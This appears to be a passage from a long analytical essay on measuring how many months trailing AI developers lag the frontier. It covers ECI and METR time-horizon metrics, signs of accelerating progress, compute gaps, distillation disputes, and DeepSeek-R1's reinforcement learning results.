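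Suppose a stronger model now scores 20%. On the first reading, it is 25 ECI points better than the old one, or 21 months of progress at the usual pace. On the second, it is 12.5 points better, or 11 months. If both models score 99% on every older benchmark, those benchmarks can't show which reading is right. Stitching fails here because every test is either saturated or too new, so the top of the scale can stretch or shrink by a factor of two without contradicting any score. Mid-range scores from later models will determine the slope, and the earlier estimates will then change.

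If a trailing model scores 8% on the new test, dividing its score gap by the pace gives a lag of nine months on one reading and four and a half on the other. The look-up gives the same lag on both, because the order of the three models doesn't change. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so claims about the size of an advance have no firm basis. This is a serious objection to the division but a much weaker one to the look-up.

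Even the order becomes doubtful if the two developers' models were scored on different new tests and few models were scored on both. The order also depends on one number being a fair summary of a model. In Krakauer's data, a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, though the later figure comes from just four models. Saturation may account for part of the drop, because three of the four tests were MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and small differences between nearly full scores are largely noise.

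### Longer tasks

Time horizons have no maximum score, but measuring them requires tasks that the best models fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite was adequate for only a few weeks. In early March, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the suite "nearly saturated".

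Later in March METR (2026) tested how far Opus 4.6's figure depended on choices in the analysis. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the data did little to constrain the curve at that end:

- Excluding the public tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The cause was almost entirely a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
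- Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

Counterintuitively, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. METR's fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few careless failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve. A flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon.

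A drop in the leading model's horizon from 12 hours to nine is 0.4 doublings, or 1.7 months. If the trailing model's horizon is much shorter, the same change in method may hardly affect it, and the measured lag shrinks by nearly the whole 1.7 months. Errors that change both horizons by the same factor cancel, because the lag depends on the ratio of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but this bias remains untested.

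Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the scores of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lag calculated from two horizons in the two-to-30-minute range will probably be too long. This mainly affects older and weaker models, since difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes.

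By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

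The extension's week-long tasks are longer than any in the old suite, so METR can measure the strongest models again. Such tasks are hard to time because few people will spend a working week on a test problem. In the old suite, long tasks were more likely than short ones to have a researcher's estimate instead of a measured time. METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A fourfold error is two doublings, or about seven months of progress. Errors on different tasks partly cancel, but only if the suite has many long tasks.

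The open-ended tasks are still too hard to distinguish between models. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Because every model scored zero on usefulness, nobody can yet calculate a lag from that measure.

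## What a month is worth when progress speeds up

Even if every benchmark had room at the top, a lag in months would be hard to interpret, because the frontier gains more capability in some months than in others. The score gap, the pace and the lag fit together like distance, speed and time:

score gap = pace of the frontier × lag

In early 2026 the average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points. At 7 points a year it takes nearly 14 months, and at 28 points a year about three and a half.

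The same formula means the gap can widen while the lag stays constant. Suppose a developer trails by six months while the frontier gains 14 points a year, so the gap is 7 points. On 1 January the frontier's pace doubles to 28 points a year, while the trailing developer continues at 14. By 1 July the gap has grown to 14 points, but the look-up still gives a lag of six months, because the trailing model has only just reached the frontier's 1 January level. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching nine months by the end of the year, when the gap is 21 points.

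A look-up therefore shows an acceleration only after a delay equal to the lag. To keep its lag at six months, the trailing developer would have to double its own pace from July, and it would still end up 14 points behind instead of 7. A government that treats the lag as time to prepare would still have six months, but it would have to prepare for twice as much progress.

### The acceleration of 2024

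The best-documented change of pace happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the capabilities of frontier models, and estimated both the slopes and the breakpoint's date from the data. The fit put the breakpoint in April 2024, with capabilities rising by 0.352 raw units a year before it and 0.689 after. At about 24 ECI points to the raw unit, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 16. In a later analysis of the index itself, Epoch AI got about 8 and 15.

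The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just under the team's threshold of 2 for an acceleration. The method's false alarm rate matters more than the threshold. The team tested the method on artificial benchmark scores for simulated models with known rates of progress. When all the models doubled their pace and the scores had a moderate amount of random error, the method detected the change within two or three months. When nothing had accelerated, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of random error and the length of the record.

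With so many false alarms, someone who thought an acceleration was as likely as not would raise that probability only to about 72% after an alarm, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

Further investigation has mostly supported the 2024 break. METR's researchers had separately found signs that the doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to four in 2024, a 75% acceleration. At a four-month lag, this means the frontier model can handle tasks twice as long as the trailing model can, up from 1.5 times as long. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration in time horizons, 40% in October 2024.

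Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data. The analysts fitted each curve to the early part of a record, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures (the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index), a single straight line predicted less accurately than a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the analysts couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

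The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line did best. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to see. The test also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In work that is harder to check, the frontier may have sped up less, and a month may be worth less than the ECI suggests.

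With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models begins in mid-September 2024 at 137.3, nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. A jump like this puts rivals further behind once, while the steeper slope means that every later month represents more points of progress.

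The frontier moves at the pace of whichever company leads. In a comment thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration, so it is now faster again and has caught up. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, and the frontier's pace has not doubled twice.

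### From 159 in April to 174 in November

The latest records look like a second acceleration. GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the record on 23 April 2026, scored 159.35 in Epoch AI's May table. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the record to 174, the frontier figure in Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data. That is a rise of almost 15 points in 200 days, or about 27 points a year.

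But these two scores come from different fits of the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score had risen to 161.29 in Epoch AI's August table and 161.71 in September. Measured from the September score, the frontier gained 12.3 points in the 200 days, or 22 a year. The mistake is easy to make because the September table also lists the ordinary GPT-5.5 at 158.67, and anyone who checks the April figure of about 159 against that model may conclude that the scale hasn't changed.

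Even the figure of 22 combines a September score with a November one. A proper comparison would use both models' scores from the November fit. If GPT-5.5 Pro gained another point in that refit, the pace falls to about 21.

The difference matters for anyone converting points to months:

| Pace of the frontier | Points a year | Time to gain 8 points | Score gap at a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
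| Before April 2024 | 8 | 12 months | 4 points |
| Trend since September 2024 | 14 | 6.9 months | 7 points |
| April to November 2026, from the September score | 22 | 4.4 months | 11 points |
| April to November 2026, from the May score | 27 | 3.6 months | 13.5 points |

The bottom two rows depend heavily on their end dates, because a record-breaking model had just come out. No model in the September table beat Claude Fable 5's 162.48 between 9 June and the middle of August, so the pace over those two months was zero. From 13 August to 9 November, it was 48 points a year. Neither figure is useful for converting a gap.

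A fairer test is whether 174 would have been surprising under the old trend. Epoch AI's line, fitted to records up to June, reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.05 for the next frontier model. The new record is 6 points above the line, or five months early, and at the top of the interval. If the trend hasn't changed, a model should be that far ahead about one time in 20. That is decent evidence of a faster pace, but it comes from one model, and Ho and colleagues' method would need another two or three months of data to confirm even a doubling of the pace.

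Some evidence also comes from inside Anthropic, which METR studied for 11 weeks between August and October. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The rise from 14 to 22 points a year is a factor of 1.6, which is compatible with these figures. Outsiders can't check much of the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

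The assessment charts Anthropic's models, some unreleased, on an index called AECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed pairs of models 1.6 to 1.7 points apart and calculated that this gap equals three weeks of progress at the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year. At 14 points a year, the same gap would be six weeks. dprkay also found that a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the chart, so the slope may not have fully doubled.

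For a gap measured at the end of 2026, it seems reasonable to convert it to months at both 14 and 22 points a year and report the range. An 8-point gap would be between four and seven months.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, shows a much larger acceleration. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the imitative first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the paper cited here, proposes that developers adopt pretraining loss as a standard measure. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*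 (2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other fits give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If the frontier's pace on the ECI had also risen sevenfold, it would be 98 points a year, and a one-month gap would equal about 8 points. The record score would have passed 220 by November. So the sevenfold figure can't be used to estimate how much capability a month represents.

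Loss and capability had already diverged in the other direction, with capability rising while loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Those two models are 27 points apart on the ECI. OpenAI's loss was therefore nearly flat for most of the period in which the frontier was gaining 14 points a year.

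That flatness also explains why the ratio is so large, since almost any improvement is large relative to a slope close to zero. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is partly a catch-up and could end when the backlog runs out. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

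Anthropic's figures fit that reading fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this curve also steepens in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can use the curves to work out how many months one trails the other.

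METR sees no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index. Three of its researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra length in their answers. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on lower loss in different proportions over time. Mowshowitz also gives two reasons to doubt the loss data: OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison, and the sample of code is small.

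### Long leads and sudden jumps

The ECI record rises in steps, so a pace in points per year is an average. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model raised the record every 53 days on average, by an average of 2.2 points. The steps ranged from 0.3 points, when GPT-5 Pro followed GPT-5, to 6 points, when o1 followed o1-mini. The number of steps also depends on the fit, because Claude Fable 5 is just below GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's August table and just above it in September's.

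According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the record for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. While a record stands, the frontier's pace is zero, and a lag in months can make a tiny gap in capability look large. Epoch AI dates one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024 and gives it 125.98 points, against 126.19 for the original GPT-4. The look-up puts it more than ten months behind the frontier on its release day, even though it was only 0.21 points below the best model, a difference too small to notice in use.

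A large step creates the opposite problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Using its cybersecurity index, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5, released later that month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests of exploit-writing, on which models could still score much higher. The two models had looked about equal at first because scores on several of the older tests were already near the maximum.

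If Mythos Preview counts as released, a rival exactly on the old trend immediately fell seven months behind it, meaning the rival would need seven months at the usual pace to match it. Dividing the score gap by the pace shows this at once, but the look-up doesn't. After a jump like this, a short look-up lag is a poor guide to how long a rival will take to reach the new frontier.

In this case, open-weight models caught up faster than the old trend implied. They were already four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, so at the usual pace they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. UK AISI found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because those networks are only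 a small part of what Epoch AI's index covers. But it suggests that when the leader jumps ahead by several months' worth of progress, its followers don't necessarily take that many extra months to catch up.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Analysts who extend a line through past lags assume that the frontier and its followers will keep their relative speeds. Such forecasts rarely include a date on which they can be checked, but Doubleword's did. Lags on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and in June 2026 Doubleword projected that they would reach zero around 3 December.

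The same post gives a good reason to doubt the line. Doubleword repeated the exercise on each of the 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis gave results. The average lag across all 18 stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. On the coding index the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it had grown moderately, so the apparent convergence was largely limited to coding. It also couldn't continue for long, because a lag of one or two months can't shrink much further unless open-weight models take the lead.

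The falling line was off by three months from the 93 days that Raschka measured on 3 December. The flat average was closer but still off by nearly two months in the other direction.

Raschka used the Progress Index, so the comparison isn't exact. Measuring the lag with the current Intelligence Index wouldn't settle the matter either, because Artificial Analysis has replaced several of the index's tests since June. But UK AISI put the same open-weight model about five months behind on cybersecurity, which also makes a lag of zero hard to believe.

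To keep to the line, open-weight developers also had to progress faster than its gentle slope suggested. In mid-June the newest leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was level with a closed model from 5 March. To have no lag on 3 December, open-weight developers had to cover nine months of frontier progress in five and a half, about 1.6 times the frontier's pace. Any acceleration at the frontier in those months would have raised the required speed, and in November the record jumped to 174.

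## Why the open–closed gap is not the price of a training method

The four-month lag of open-weight models doesn't measure what a developer would lose by giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning, because the developers of the leading open-weight models use the method too. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert, writing as natolambert, describes "extensive RL" as part of what it takes to reach the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and says the method now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to.

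Open-weight models also trailed closed ones before either group relied on outcome-based rewards, and they still trail now that both do. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, and both came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

An observed lag is the net result of causes that lengthen it and causes that shorten it. Suppose a chip shortage sets one developer back seven months, but it recovers three by copying a rival's outputs. Another developer copies nothing and has a milder shortage, which sets it back four months. Both trail by four months. If either stopped using reinforcement learning, it might fall another month behind or another twenty, and we can't tell which from the four-month lag.

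### Training compute

The clearest difference between the groups is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The table below gives Epoch AI's compute estimates, in units of 10²⁴ operations, next to its ECI scores from May 2026.

| Model | Release | Weights | Compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 125.96 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | 147.43 |
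| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 | 140.79 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148.22 |

GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, though Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Having less compute lengthens the lag, but a given difference in compute doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Kimi K2.5 beat the original GPT-4 by 22 points with just over a quarter of the compute, because training methods and data had improved in the three years between them.

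In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer with few chips can also test fewer ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Ho concludes that compute matters more than anything else for competing at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. He thinks the American lead over China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production.

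A gap of the usual size can arise between two models that both had the training method in question. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart. Both are reasoning models, but they differ by 9.2 ECI points, which is more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models. By the look-up method, gpt-oss-120b was over seven months behind the frontier on its release day. GPT-5 had about 13 times the compute, though that may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI may also have kept some of its best techniques out of a model that anyone can download.

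### Staff, data and the time it takes to copy

Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Ho thinks the richest companies probably have the best researchers as a result, which would lengthen everyone else's lag. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes access to talent in the US and China as very similar. Salaries are weak evidence either way, since they don't measure what the researchers produce.

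The difficulty of getting good training data probably lengthens the lag too, at least for smaller companies. Lambert says the hardest part of building a modern training set is often finding good questions, especially ones with a carefully designed environment for reinforcement learning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that this probably won't hold China back for long, because a data-supply business is cheap to start and Chinese firms will meet the demand. Large technology companies also have their own data, such as ByteDance's video.

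Following another developer also causes delay. When OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Ho points out that even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need, say, three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. This delay could largely explain a lag of a few months. A leading company that gave up reinforcement learning would still make its own discoveries in other areas, so it wouldn't suffer the same delay there.

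### Distillation

Distillation works in the other direction, and how much it shortens the lag became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects puts DeepSeek's share at just over 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers too few to have had any real effect on its next model. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Together these might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. The demonstrations used to refine Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens.

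On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. They accused Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also described prompts that make a model write out the reasoning behind an answer, which its developer normally hides. They said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

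China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, translated by Sinocism, 2026). Borrowing does go both ways, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

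The ministry had made a more specific argument in July, after the release of Kimi K3. It cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. This is a fair point about the newest American models, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older ones. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, and natolambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on it.

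AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 selected answers from o1 to build training examples for an Alibaba model. A US official quoted in the article says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents can't settle which view is right, because they show that developers distil but not how much worse their models would be otherwise.

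Ho roughly estimates how much compute distillation saves. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models. The largest scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest scored only 33.8%. Judged by GPQA Diamond, distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of several compared with ordinary pretraining. Judged by a mathematics test, it reduced it by several orders of magnitude. Across a wider range of abilities, Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut compute several-fold but not tenfold. That would make up for much of the compute shortage, but not all of it.

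Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express distillation's effect in months. Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts and mainly give the model a starting point. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, he judges that it made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3.

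The US agencies' strong claim is hard to reconcile with this account of how developers train their models, but assuming no effect would also be wrong. The size of the effect may also change. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. Interconnected expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent Chinese developers the most. The open–closed lag would then grow even though no developer had given up a training method.

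Distillation also means that an open-weight model can benefit from outcome-based reinforcement learning twice, once through its own training and once through its teacher's.

### Country and licence

Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. This lag reflects a mix of many of the same causes as the open–closed gap. Export controls, salaries, distillation and release habits all differ between the two countries. Most of the leading open-weight models are also Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap heavily and their lags aren't independent evidence.

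China also has closed models, which helps a little in separating the causes. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's service, scored 149.08 in the May ECI table. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later, scored 151.60. Keeping its weights private hadn't put Alibaba ahead, which suggests that publishing weights is not in itself much of a handicap.

The choice of licence alone can change the measured lag by months. Meta led open-weight development with its Llama models, but on 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.11, as a closed model. The best model that Epoch AI listed as open-weight that day was Kimi K2.5. The frontier had reached Kimi K2.5's level eight months earlier and Muse Spark's level two months earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag would have dropped from eight months to two that day without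 any change in how models were trained.

### Models that developers have not released

All of these lags are measured against models on the market, but the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition and was still months from release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected organisations did.

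Different release habits distort the comparison between developers. If a frontier company tests a finished model for two months before releasing it and its follower publishes within days, a four-month lag between releases means a lag of about six months between finished models.

How much a lag behind released models understates the lag behind what exists depends on the method. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 and estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the first released model to score higher. Counting instead from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview adds only nine days. (GPT-5.4 Pro must also have existed inside OpenAI before its release, but outsiders don't know for how long.)

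Mythos Preview makes much more difference to the forward lag. scaling01 extended the trends of individual Chinese developers and estimated that one of them would match Mythos Preview between 6.6 and 12.5 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The true wait was probably near the short end, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just under seven months after the announcement.

### The comparison that would answer the question

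Measuring how far a developer would fall behind by giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning would require the same developer to train two models with the same compute and data, one with the method and one without. The difference in their scores, divided by the frontier's average gain in score per month, would give the lag in months.

"The same compute" has to mean the same total. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, and a developer that gave it up could spend that compute on more pretraining or a larger model. If the imitative model gets less compute, the comparison measures that loss as well as the loss of the method. The imitative model should also have access to the same questions, with demonstrations in place of rewards, but not to answers written by the model trained with reinforcement learning, unless the developer allows distillation.

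For a controlled comparison, a frontier company would have to pay for a second large model that it didn't intend to sell, so outsiders have to look for near matches among existing models. The closest are pairs that start from the same base model. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two removes most differences in staff, pretraining data and architecture. Their compute is close but not equal, at an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for the March 2025 version of V3, according to Epoch AI. V3 is also a poor stand-in for a model trained purely by imitation if DeepSeek refined it using R1's answers or some outcome-based rewards.

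Models that one company releases together are the next best evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out long working before it answers, on 14 April 2025 and the reasoning model o3 two days later. Export controls and salaries can't explain any difference between them. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute either model took, and it may have intended GPT-4.1 to be a cheaper product. It had also announced o3 four months earlier, so the two days between the releases understate the gap between the models.

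Many benchmark tables list Claude models both with and without "thinking". Comparing the two scores for a single reasoning model measures the value of working longer on an answer. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the weights are the same and the model has had all of that training in both cases.

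## How much capability outcome-based reinforcement learning adds

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled test. DeepSeek took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it further by rewarding correct results, without giving it any worked solutions. This raised the share of problems it solved on the first attempt in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

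At each training step the model got 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, and a program checked the results. (A second reward covered only the layout of the answer.) Each attempt's weight was its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

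DeepSeek named the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own working and tried other approaches.

The gain of 62 percentage points overstates what the method adds, because a base model has had no training in answering questions and ordinary refinement would also have raised its score. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base with demonstrations and some reinforcement learning, solves 39.2%. R1-Zero scores 39 points higher than V3.

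The base model's training data may also have included reasoning from other companies' models, since DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had used. It therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model existed. After reinforcement learning, this small model solved 22.3% of the 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own refined version. On the 2025 contest, the figures were 18.1% and 4.6%. The gains are smaller than with the large model, but reasoning copied from other companies' models can't explain them.

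### Copying a model that learned from outcomes

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model improves more through outcome-based reinforcement learning or by imitating a stronger model. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another only to imitate 800,000 examples it had generated with R1, its finished reasoning model.

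| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (contest programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after imitating R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Imitation produced higher scores than reinforcement learning on every test. A developer that can copy a rival's reasoning model would therefore have lost nothing by skipping its own reinforcement learning on a model of this size, at least if it had to choose between the two. But the student scored below its teacher throughout, and DeepSeek expects that adding reinforcement learning to the imitation would have raised the student's scores substantially.

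The ECI shows the same pattern. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scores 136.37, while Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's own newest model of that size, scores 127.51. Imitation alone therefore added about 9 points and left the DeepSeek-trained model only 1.6 points below the January 2025 version of R1.

The DeepSeek paper says that models trained on a strong teacher model's outputs consistently beat models trained on human-written data. It suggests that this is because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them. A developer that gave up both reinforcement learning and distillation would have to pay experts to write out their reasoning in full, including the failed attempts.

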